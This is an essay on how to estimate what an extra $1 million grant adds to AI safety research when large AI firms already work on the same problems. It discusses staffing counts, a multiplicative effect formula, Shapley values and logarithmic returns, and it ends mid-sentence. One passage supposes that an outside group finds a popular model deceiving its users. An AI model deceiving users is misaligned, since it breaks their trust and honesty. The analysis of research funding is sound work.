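# What extra funding adds to AI safety research when large firms already work on the same problems

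## Who does AI safety research, and what does it mean for a grant to make a difference?

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. A typical project might test whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Much of this work happens inside the large AI firms, which train the most capable models and have their own safety teams. The main ones are Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). The rest happens in independent organisations, usually nonprofits or university groups that depend on grants.

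Suppose a donor has $1 million to give. A nonprofit with eight staff wants the money to study whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to what the model will do next. A bigger team at one of the large firms is already working on the same question, with models that nobody outside the firm has seen. If a researcher costs about $300,000 a year, including overheads, the gift pays for three more people for a year. Even if they are excellent researchers with an excellent plan, the donor still has to ask what their work would change, since the firm's team will continue with or without the gift.

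### Making a difference

The donor wants counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If the nonprofit publishes a good test in June, and the firm would have published an equivalent one the following March, the grant's impact is that the test is available nine months earlier.

Making a difference is not the same as deserving credit. The nonprofit can deserve its name on the paper and the citations from other researchers even if the paper makes little difference to the world. Firms' own researchers also think about their work in this way. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, a recruitment notice for Google DeepMind's main team on severe AI risks, write that for much of the team's work it seems plausible that nobody else would have done it. Recruiters have a reason to overstate their team's importance,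 but an organisation that asks for $1 million should be able to make a similar claim about its own work.

Donors also tend to judge an organisation by its record, which reflects the average return on everything it has spent. A new gift is marginal funding, meaning money added to what others have already committed, so its value depends on what the organisation would do with the extra money. A group of ten with several famous papers may have no better use for an eleventh salary than tidying up old code. If an organisation has spent $10 million and produced results that the donor values at $50 million, its average return is five to one. But if the tenth million added only $2 million of that value, two to one is a better estimate of the return on the eleventh.

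The usual reason for the gap is diminishing returns, which means that each further dollar spent on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before. The first team to test a new model for dangerous behaviour finds the obvious failures, and the fifth mostly finds them again. (Returns can also rise for a while. A young organisation that spent its first million on recruiting may do much more with its second.) So it matters a good deal how many people are already working on the problem.

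### How many people do the work

Nobody knows exactly how many people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice, estimated in 2025 that technical AI safety research had about 600 full-time equivalents at some 70 organisations, compared with about 300 in 2022. He estimated that policy, governance and other non-technical work had another 500 or so. He listed the organisations he knew of, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made what he called an intuitive guess.

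Readers soon found one organisation on McAleese's list twice, but the figures for firms were a bigger problem. He counted 30 people at Google DeepMind, while one reader thought the company's safety team had more than 40. He also counted only teams that work on safety full time, which leaves out an engineer at a firm who spends a third of her week on it. A list of organisations is also likely to miss a lone professor with two interested students. Another reader noticed that the new list had raised the figures for past years as well, and suggested that the true current number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in how he modelled earlier years. Some of the apparent doubling since 2022 comes from the list including more organisations, rather than from growth in the field.

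Even if McAleese's estimate is taken at face value, safety research seems to have grown about as fast as the AI sector and much more slowly than OpenAI, the sector's fastest-growing firm. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21 per cent a year. Research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by about 23 per cent a year since 2022, according to figures in Fortune (2026), but OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by roughly 97 per cent a year, enough to multiply it more than sevenfold in three years. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match.

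It is hard to find out how many of the firms' employees work on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, includes a questionnaire that asks for the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers. The report includes no answer from Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, which was "10+".

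For OpenAI, there is at least sworn testimony that about 200 people work on safety. It came from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of the company's board, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The figure is taken from the headline of a live court update, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), which is a reporter's short note rather than a transcript, so it may be imprecise. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Two hundred people would be a little over 4 per cent of the March total, and that share would shrink unless safety hiring kept pace.

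The best-known estimate of safety staff across several firms comes from Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist. Early in 2026 she asked the firms for staffing figures and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Olson's article in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Of the safety staff, 119 were at Anthropic. The count included temporary fellows and people who had joined programmes that pay for reports of software flaws, but it must also have missed staff whose profiles do not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the numbers were too low but declined to provide better ones.

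Google DeepMind's figure is the vaguest of the three. In 2024 its AGI safety team considered any count from 30 to 50 people defensible, depending on who was included, and excluding staff who work on the safety of current products. The team was then growing by more than a third a year. If that pace continued for two more years, it would now have between 55 and 95 people, but it has not published a current figure.

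None of the three discloses a safety budget either. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new team for controlling very advanced AI, but it dissolved the team within a year. The published figures are mostly for money that firms give away, such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Spending inside the firms can only be estimated by multiplying the number of staff by the cost of each. At an assumed $600,000 each, Glass.ai's 373 people would cost about $220 million a year, excluding large experiments. The donor's $1 million is less than 0.5 per cent of that.

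### What each side has

Google DeepMind's safety team has advantages over outsiders besides money. Farquhar and Shah list access to the newest models, information about how Google made them, and a great deal of computing power. The information matters because outsiders can question a finished model through a paid interface, but cannot see, as Google DeepMind's team can, which training data or stage of training produced a worrying answer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) includes a project on how different parts of Gemini's later training shape its safety behaviour, which nobody could have done without Gemini's training records.

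Firms also have the engineers to put a result to use. The same team worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring into the AI agents that Google runs internally, and helped install probes in Gemini. Probes are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. An independent organisation that invents a better probe has to persuade a firm to install it.

Outside researchers get little access to companies' models. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 in credits for its models, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. A grant can easily replace those credits, but it cannot buy a look inside an unreleased model, which Anthropic reserves for a "very limited number" of testing partners and OpenAI for assessors it trusts. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba let anyone download their models and examine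 how they work inside, and DeepSeek even releases versions saved partway through training. Google DeepMind publishes tools for studying the insides of Gemma, its family of downloadable models. An independent group can therefore do serious work on how such systems function in general, but much less on what is hidden inside the newest commercial model.

In return, outsiders can publish what they like. The Future of Life Institute counts 46 papers on extreme risks from Anthropic between January 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. That is a respectable output, but it includes only what the companies decided to release. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that most of their team's work on safeguards is unpublished, as is its recent experimental work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot the flaws. Lennart Finke, who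 measured the safety share of the firms' publications, says that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind report more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay from an unknown number of people, though it is what one would expect of a company with competitors.

An independent organisation also has no product to defend. If it finds that a popular model deceives its users, it can say so immediately, while a firm's employee with the same finding has to consider a launch date and possibly a lawsuit. This freedom has limits, since an outside group that depends on a firm for early access to models also has something to lose. Farquhar and Shah, who work at one of the firms, say that they often have ideas which gain little from being inside a large firm, and that it can be better to pursue those externally. Their team has advised on more than 70 outside pieces of work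 in two years. Because they are trying to recruit people into the firm, their view is decent evidence that the $1 million could fund a useful project, though it doesn't show whether someone else was already about to do the same work.

### Where safety spending ends

All these figures depend on how one defines safety, and people disagree about the definition. Researchers worried about AI safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings steer its training. The technique is also a large part of why chatbots are pleasant enough to sell. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire lists it under "immediate product safety", apart from more fundamental research. The institute also leaves papers on hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) out of its count of safety research, though a hospital that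 used a model to summarise patients' records might consider hallucinations a safety problem.

Kolter's figure of 200 people includes those who build guardrails, write the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave, and carry out investigations. Any company that wanted to keep its customers and stay out of court would do some of this work but not all of it, and the same person often does both kinds. Anthropic objected to the Glass.ai count on the grounds that safety work is spread across all its key teams rather than confined to one function. That may well be true, but it also makes any count of safety staff impossible to check.

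The line has become harder to draw in the past two years. Google DeepMind's team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because it thought they were poor guides to future dangers, but it now works closely with the product teams. Shah and Farquhar say that a huge number of teams across Google help assess severe risks. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI later folded its safety work into its research division. A count by team name would show a fall in safety staff after each such change, even if every researcher stayed on the same project.

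Counting publications does not solve the problem. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles which were about safety. By this count, Anthropic's safety share was falling and OpenAI's was rising. Readers pointed out that he had missed a separate Anthropic site where much of its safety work appears, and that Google DeepMind's many papers on biology and other sciences make its safety share look small. The objection that seems fatal is that firms publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of all their research is about safety.

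In practice, a donor should count only the people who work on the question the grant would fund. Three more researchers would add 1.5 per cent to the 200 people with safety jobs at OpenAI. But if six of those 200 study whether a model's written reasoning is trustworthy, three more would increase that group by half. The other 194, working on content filters or usage rules, would not help answer that question.

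## How do you estimate what an extra grant adds?

Paying for three more researchers does not guarantee three researchers' worth of extra progress. Another donor may have been about to pay for them. One of them may leave a useful safety job to take the post, or a firm may publish the same result a few months later. And it is always possible that nobody uses what they find. A donor can't know any of this exactly, but can make a guess about each and multiply the guesses together:

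effect = grant × f × output per dollar × (1 − s) × c × u

The grant multiplied by the output per dollar is what the project would produce if nobody else reacted to it. Research has no natural unit, so let one unit be what a competent million-dollar project turns out, perhaps a new test, the code to run it and a paper about it. The output per dollar has to be a marginal figure, so it should already be lower on a crowded question. (Many estimates assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending adds the same amount.)

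The new-money share, f, is the fraction of the grant that adds to the project's funding after other donors adjust their giving. If a foundation would have given the project $200,000 but hears about a $1 million grant and gives the money to someone else, the project gains only $800,000 and f is 0.8. The foundation's money still does some good elsewhere, which a fuller estimate would include.

The offset share, s, is the fraction of the project's output that is cancelled out because the project leads firms or researchers to do less other safety work. For example, a nonprofit that hires a researcher away from a university may stop another useful safety project.

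The uncovered share, c, is the part of a result's useful life during which nobody else would have produced it.

The use value, u, is the chance that someone uses the result, multiplied by the good it then does. A result has a u of 1 if a large firm is certain to adopt it and it then works as its inventors hoped. If the chance of adoption is only 50 per cent, u is 0.5. The value can also be negative, since some safety research makes AI systems easier to sell, and a donor may think that faster sales are dangerous. Harm is subtracted, so a project with a 40 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing two units of harm has a u of 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2.

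### If someone else would have done it later

Most people would agree that a donor shouldn't pay for work a firm will soon do anyway. However, it can be unclear whether the firm will do the work next month or in three years, and it might change its mind. The uncovered share has to allow for both the possible delay and the chance that the firm never does the work.

Suppose a result stays useful for T months, after which models have changed so much that nobody needs it. Without the grant, there is a chance q that someone else would produce the same result t months later. In that case the grant buys only the first t months, which is t/T of the useful life. There is also a chance of 1 − q that nobody else would ever produce it, and then the grant buys all of it. The average is

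c = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (t/T) = 1 − q(1 − t/T)

If a firm has a 90 per cent chance of producing the result six months later, and the result matters for 36 months, then c is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 6/36), or 0.25. The project is therefore worth 25 per cent of its face value: 10 points come from the chance that the firm doesn't produce the result, and 15 from having the result six months early if it does.

This assumes that a result does the same good in every month of its life. If a firm is going to launch a dangerous model in month four, a test that catches the problem in month one may do nearly all its good before the firm's own test would have appeared, in which case a c of 0.25 is much too low. The choice of T also affects u. If a donor decides that results stay useful for 12 months instead of 36, c rises from 0.25 to 0.55, but a result that lasts a third as long probably does about a third as much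 good. Lowering u from 0.5 to 0.17 to reflect that reduces the product of c and u from 0.125 to about 0.09.

### Three grants of $1 million

Three hypothetical grants each buy one unit of output. Grant A pays an independent organisation to improve a method that large firms already pursue, such as checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Grant B pays outside investigators to examine a firm's models and publish what they find. Grant C pays for work on a topic that the firms ignore, perhaps an unfashionable branch of theory. All the inputs in the table are guesses to show how the calculation works, not data from real projects.

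| Grant of $1 million | f | s | c | u | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: improves a method firms already pursue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| B: outside investigation of a firm's models | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.168 |
| C: a topic firms ignore | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.077 |

For grant A, other donors withdraw $200,000, which leaves 0.8 of a unit. Reductions in other safety work offset a fifth of that, leaving 0.64. The firms would have supplied three quarters of the remainder themselves, which leaves 0.16. The work has a 50% chance of being adopted, so the grant adds an expected 0.08 of a unit.

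Grant B does about twice as well. A firm is unlikely to publish an unflattering study of its own product, so c is high. For instance, a 30 per cent chance that someone else would do the same study a year later could give a value of 0.8. But a firm that doesn't like the findings can ignore them, so u is only 0.3.

Grant C ranks last by a small margin, even though its topic is the one firms neglect most. Donors have good reason to like neglected topics, because neglect raises c from 0.25 to 0.9, but u for grant C is only a fifth of what it is for grant A. Donors can't tell from neglect alone why firms ignore a topic. If firms ignore it because there is no money in it, the grant may be a bargain. If they looked at it and couldn't see what anyone would do with the answer, the donor is paying for a paper that no one will use.

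### Which guesses matter most

The formula is a product, so a 10 per cent error in f, 1 − s, c or u changes the answer by 10 per cent. But some of these factors are harder for a donor to estimate than others. A few calls to other funders may be enough to estimate f to within about a fifth. A guess about what a firm will publish next year, or whether its engineers will adopt an outsider's method, could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

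In the example, no correction to f and s could put grant A ahead of grant B. Even if no other donor withdrew money and no other safety work stopped, A would only reach 0.125. A change in c could put A ahead, either because the chance that a firm would do the same work was below 57 per cent instead of 90, or because the firm would take more than 17 months instead of six. Grant C would move from last place to first if the chance of use were 22 per cent instead of 10. So a donor with a week for research should spend most of it finding out what the firms are working on and who would use the result.

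Multiplying averages can also mislead, because firms tend to want the same results they would have produced themselves. Suppose a topic has an even chance of becoming a priority for the firms. If it does, they will use the result (u is 0.9) but would soon have had it anyway (c is 0.1). If it doesn't, u is 0.1 and c is 0.9. Both average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the true product is 0.09 in both cases, so the estimate is nearly three times the true value.

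A donor can also make the opposite mistake and count duplication in both s and c. Suppose a firm drops its own study of written reasoning when it hears about grant A. The donor has already allowed for that study in c, since q is the chance that the firm would have finished it. Only other safety work that stops because of the grant belongs in s. If the donor also counted the abandoned study in s, raising s from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimate for A would fall from 0.08 to 0.01. Dropping the study might even be beneficial if the firm's researchers moved to another safety problem.

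A more basic difficulty with output per dollar is that the next dollar may not achieve as much, or as little, as the last one. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise donors who assume that it will achieve about the same. They imagine a farmer whose field contains lumps of hardened magma that take two people to lift. If she concluded that a second worker would lift nothing because the first lifted nothing, she would never hire anyone and the lumps would stay in her field. Their real examples are campaigns against harmful social customs, which may seem to achieve nothing until enough people give up the custom and the rest follow.

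Some studies can't begin without a minimum budget. If one needs at least $1 million and other donors would have given only $200,000, it won't happen without the grant. The grant then adds a whole study, not 0.8 of one, and the donor should set f at 1. A donor therefore needs to ask what the organisation would do with 80 per cent of the money, and the answer is often in its budget.

### When a firm and a nonprofit share a result

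Comparing the world with a grant to the world without it gives odd results when two groups contribute to the same thing. Suppose a firm and a nonprofit find the same flaw in a model in the same week, and either report would have been enough to get it fixed. The flaw would have been fixed without the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's counterfactual impact is zero. The same reasoning applies to the firm, so their impacts add up to zero even though the flaw was fixed. Now suppose the firm has to supply the model and the nonprofit has to supply the method, and neither can find the flaw alone. The flaw would not have been found if either had been missing, so each is credited with all of the impact, and the total is twice what they achieved.

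Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should use a different measure for such cases, the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups share what they achieve together. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. If either the firm or the nonprofit could do the work alone, whichever joins first adds everything and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. If the work needs both, whichever joins second adds everything, so each again gets half.

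Under the Shapley value, the shares always add up to the total, and parties who contribute equally get equal shares. The order in which they acted makes no difference, so nobody can gain credit by waiting until others have committed. Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time, get half each. The same method divides blame for harm. In an example from Sempere, ten people each rebuild OpenAI's GPT-2 and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Each can claim to have made no difference, because the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame.

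Sempere argues that donors who try to maximize their counterfactual impact can end up doing less good. Say Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project needs both donations. If they give separately, each can claim only 10. Two donors who both want the largest counterfactual impact will therefore choose the joint project and do 15 units of good instead of 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so donors who maximize it will fund the separate projects.

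Another of Sempere's examples resembles the case of a small nonprofit working alongside a large firm. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35 per cent. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations, at 20 cents each. Its Shapley value is half that, 250,000 vaccinations at 40 cents each, because the reminders would be useless without the state's clinics. By Shapley value, the state pays about $18 per vaccination, so the charity still looks very cost-effective.

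But the answer depends on how one counts the parties. If the government is really ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to one eleventh and its price rises to $2.20, though nothing has changed in the clinics. A donor who wanted to use the Shapley value for a nonprofit that works with Google DeepMind would have to decide whether to count the company as one party or its safety team, security staff and Gemini engineers as three. Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle projects that achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, but point out that it needs far more information than donors ever have. The donor must know what every possible combination of the parties would have achieved. With two parties there are four combinations, including the one in which neither takes part, and with ten there are 1,024.

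### Sharing credit and choosing a grant

Even with all that information, a donor couldn't use the Shapley value to decide whether to fund the nonprofit. It gives the nonprofit half the credit both when the firm would have found the flaw anyway and when the firm could never have found it alone. The donor should spend the money elsewhere in the first case and fund the nonprofit in the second.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, made much the same objection to the simpler idea that everyone who helps has done an equal share of the good. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are ready to go, and you could either join them as a fifth or save ten people elsewhere by yourself. Your equal share of the rescue would be twenty lives, which is more than ten, so you join. But the miners would have been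 saved without you, and the ten people die. Parfit then changes the numbers so that only four people are available, including you, all four are needed, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is now only twenty-five lives, so you leave and the hundred miners die. In both cases the right choice is the one that saves the most people in total, regardless of anyone's share.

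Grant A may add nothing, because a firm's team is already working on the same problem and might solve it without the grant. The formula includes c to account for this possibility. Giving the donor an equal share of the credit for the firm's eventual success would hide it.

Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the calculation should include only people whose decisions are still open, and that anyone who has already committed is part of the background. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project, Alice should complete it, because her money will do 15 units of good there rather than the 10 it would do in a project of her own. This is right, but when everyone else's decision is fixed, the donor is the only party left in the calculation, so the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact.

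Shapley values can also mislead when the decisions are still open. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay in defence of sharing credit, uses the race for Covid vaccines as its example. A reader put numbers on a version of it that could also describe three groups looking for the same safety method. Each team has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2. The expected gain after costs is 2 with one team and 2 with two teams, but it drops to 1 with three, because the third team raises the chance of success only from 75 to 87.5 per cent, which is worth 1 and costs 2. Yet with three teams, each has a positive Shapley value of a third of a unit after costs, so a donor who funded every team with a positive value would pay for all three.

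The essay's author conceded in the discussion that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but the underlying complaint still holds. If each of three funders assumes that the other two will pay, none of them does. Donors and firms also respond to each other year after year, so a donor is usually wrong to treat the others' decisions as fixed. Parfit's remedy was to ask also whether someone belongs to a group that could have done better, and whether he could have persuaded it to. If so, he may have acted wrongly even if he did the best he could alone. For Alice and Bob, this means talking before either of them pays, and for a donor considering grant A, it means asking the firm's safety team what it plans to do.

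Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants three times, tells donors not to think only on the margin. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) argues that doing so rewards organisations for putting their most valuable work at risk. Suppose a nonprofit has enough savings to pay for an important investigation or a summer school, but not both. If it pays for the investigation and asks for help with the summer school, a donor who looks only at what the next dollar would fund sees a request for a summer school. If it spends its savings on the summer school and announces that the investigation is about to close, the same donor pays to keep the investigation going. Zvi regards donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort" as failing to cooperate with everyone else.

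He's right about the incentives, but they are a reason to include more in the estimate, not to abandon it. A donor who rewards a manufactured emergency this year will face more of them next year, and that harm is an effect of the grant. It matters more for a foundation that gives every year than for a donor who gives $1 million once. The Shapley value is still useful after a project succeeds, when several funders want to divide the credit without each claiming all of it.

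### Attempts to put numbers on AI safety

In global health, the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes estimates of how much good a donation does at each charity it recommends. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety, with results such as "$10 million to this organisation reduces the risk of extinction by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent". Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about where to donate, replied that nobody did. He argued that anyone who tried would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree widely about those numbers, and that changing them would radically change the results. After readers corrected him, he acknowledged that Sempere had built some rough models in 2021.

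Others in the discussion added reasons why the gap persists. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, pointed out that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, including one that took about eight years. Lines of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion faster than that, so an estimate is soon out of date. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates. But Austin Chen of Manifund, a funding platform, said that large grantmakers have little reason to publish theirs, since they will get their money either way and publishing only exposes them to criticism.

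Published estimates mostly measure something that comes before the effect. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) assessed a prize competition, a workshop and a social event for machine-learning professionals, and measured their benefits in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years". The organisation intended its models to support decisions, not determine them. A research year is a sensible unit for comparing a workshop with a prize, but to compare either with grant B, a donor would still have to decide what a research year is worth when a firm may be about to publish the same finding.

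Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, offered their comparison of video channels as early work towards a GiveWell for AI safety. They started with videos because the data were easiest to get and they considered technical safety research harder to assess. Their measure multiplies a video's views by its length, the share of it that people watch, and three quality weights. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a critical response, describes these weights as the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and the message's alignment with what matters. The view counts come from YouTube, but the weights are judgements, and changing them can move a channel a long way up or down. In April 2026 Chen said that Manifund had no more analyses of this kind on the way.

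Estimates for AI safety as a whole disagree about whether it should be a funding priority. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that people place on their own lives, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it, provided the spending works. Most of Jones's scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, even giving no weight to future generations. Clark (2025) condensed the usual arguments for AI safety funding into a single cost-effectiveness estimate, revised it, and concluded that malaria treatment should come first, because AI safety work might hold back the benefits of AI without making anyone safer. Neither estimate would help a donor choose between grants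 A, B and C, because a country that ought to spend a hundred times more on AI safety could still waste the next million on a study that a firm has nearly finished.

Dickens's own experience shows how rough the inputs can be. He built a quick model to compare ordinary animal advocacy with AnimalHarmBench, a test meant to improve how AI systems treat the welfare of animals, and called its inputs "extremely made-up". Artūrs Kaņepājs, who knew the project's costs, then told him that AnimalHarmBench had cost about a tenth of what he had assumed. Cost is normally the easiest input to find out because someone has a record of it, but nobody has a record of c or u.

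Dickens still thinks people should make more of these estimates, and the three grants suggest why. His objection most weakens claims about how much a gift reduces the risk of extinction, which depend on how likely extinction is. A donor choosing between A and B can ignore that likelihood if both grants address the same danger, because it would multiply both results equally.

The estimates are still very uncertain. If the donor thinks c for grant A could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and u anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, the effect of A lies between 0.016 and 0.24. If c for grant B could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95, and u from 0.1 to 0.6, the effect of B lies between 0.035 and 0.40. These ranges overlap so much that B's effect being twice as large in the table isn't enough reason by itself to prefer B.

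Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Trazzi, thought a general ranking was hopeless but saw some promise in stating assumptions first and then estimating what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. With the table's other inputs unchanged, B is the better grant if a firm is 90 per cent likely to produce A's result within a year, but A is better if the firm would take two years. The donor can't look up how long the firm will take, but can ask people there and find out later whether they were right.

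## How quickly do returns fall when firms already spend heavily?

A donor can also estimate how much another $1 million would raise the chance of solving a problem, given what everyone has already spent on it. The donor doesn't need to forecast what a particular firm will publish next year, but does need to estimate how fast returns fall as total spending grows.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) and several companion essays, Cotton-Barratt proposed a rule for problems whose difficulty nobody knows, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. He assumes that a problem is solved completely once spending reaches some threshold, and that no part of it is solved before then. Before the work starts, nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten.

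Someone that ignorant has no reason to think the threshold is more likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million than between $1 billion and $2 billion. So each doubling of total spending adds about the same chance of success. If the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of having solved the problem by the time total spending reaches z is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the chance that the next dollar solves it is the slope of that curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)). Only z changes as the money comes in, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If people have already spent ten times as much, the next dollar does a tenth as much good.

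Suppose a safety problem could cost anything from $100,000 to about $100 billion to solve, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to solve it. The range contains 20 doublings, so each adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. If firms already spend $1 billion, an extra $1 million is about one seven-hundredth of a doubling and adds 0.007 points. If they spend $20 million, the same $1 million adds 0.35 points, about 50 times as much.

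Those are the chances before any work began. If people have spent $1 billion without solving the problem, the threshold must be above $1 billion, so Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability over the rest of the range. The extra $1 million then adds about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of solving the $1 billion problem and 0.57 for the $20 million one. The crowded problem still looks much worse, but the gap narrows to a factor of about 26.

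### Counting the firms' work only once

Cotton-Barratt assumes that when other people are also funding the research, an extra dollar makes the solution arrive sooner. If total spending is $200 million a year when the solution arrives, an extra $1 million now brings it forward by a two-hundredth of a year, or just under two days. If total spending is $20 million a year, the extra $1 million brings it forward by 18 days.

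For quick estimates he values a dollar at

p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, R is current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion he tried $5 billion a year of spending, $1,000 billion a year of benefit and a 50 per cent chance of success within 100 times the spending so far. Each extra dollar then produces about $22 of benefit to society. The formula is fairly forgiving about difficulty, because y appears inside a logarithm. If success took 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the answer would only halve.

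Multiplying this method's result by c, the uncovered share from the project-level formula, would deduct the firms' work twice. The method and c both allow for the fact that the firms would probably solve the problem later anyway. For grant A, whose c is 0.25, the error would reduce the two days to half a day.

Total spending has to include money that firms will spend before the solution is needed. Suppose they have spent $1 billion and will spend another $3 billion before they launch the system that needs the solution. The donor should then use $4 billion as the total, so the gain from $1 million is 0.0018 points instead of 0.007.

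The donor still needs values for f, s and u. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the gift won't change how much other people spend. He admits this could be wrong in either direction, since others may give more after a promising result or less once a problem is well funded. He also counts the full benefit of a solution, although a firm may not use it.

### What counts as the same problem

Suppose the world has spent $20 million on checking models' written reasoning (the subject of grant A), $100 million on all methods of monitoring models, and $1 billion on all technical AI safety. The donor could then estimate that the grant adds 0.35, 0.07 or 0.007 points, depending on which total they use. A nonprofit seeking the grant has an incentive to use the smallest total, because it gives the highest estimate.

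However, solving a smaller problem also does less good. If a complete answer about written reasoning would do a fiftieth as much good as solving AI safety as a whole, then gaining 0.35 points on written reasoning is worth the same as gaining 0.007 points on AI safety as a whole. Funding the narrow topic does more good per dollar only if its share of the potential benefit is larger than its share of the spending. Spending on Grant C's topic might be only $2 million, in which case another $1 million adds 2.9 points. Before adjusting for f, s and u, Grant C does more good than Grant A if solving C's topic would do at least an eighth as much good as solving A's.

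The firms' commercial work is harder to count. Engineers who train a model to follow instructions for paying customers may learn things that a safety researcher would otherwise have to discover. If that work doubles the relevant total, it halves the value of the grant. A reasonable approach is to count each project in proportion to how much it helps answer the grant's question, which for most product work is a little.

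### Whether real fields follow the rule

Cotton-Barratt argues that the rule for a single problem also roughly works for a field of many problems if their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and the hard problems aren't systematically more valuable. Researchers solve the cheap problems first, then need about ten times the money to solve a similar number of problems that are ten times as hard.

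If that is right, a field whose funding grows by a steady percentage each year should produce results at a constant rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in 1978 for what he considered first-rate scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on drug research has grown exponentially, though he concedes that drug companies may have problems other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

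Returns may fall more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. AI safety is a new field by most standards. If progress follows the square root of spending, an extra $1 million does about seven times as much good on top of $20 million as on top of $1 billion. If progress is logarithmic, it does 50 times as much. Counting eminent people is a poor way to measure progress, so this is weak evidence, but the difference between seven and 50 is large enough to change which grant a donor picks.

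### Researchers who duplicate each other

Economists usually describe the same decline with a power law. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, assume, apart from a term for upgrades to existing products, that

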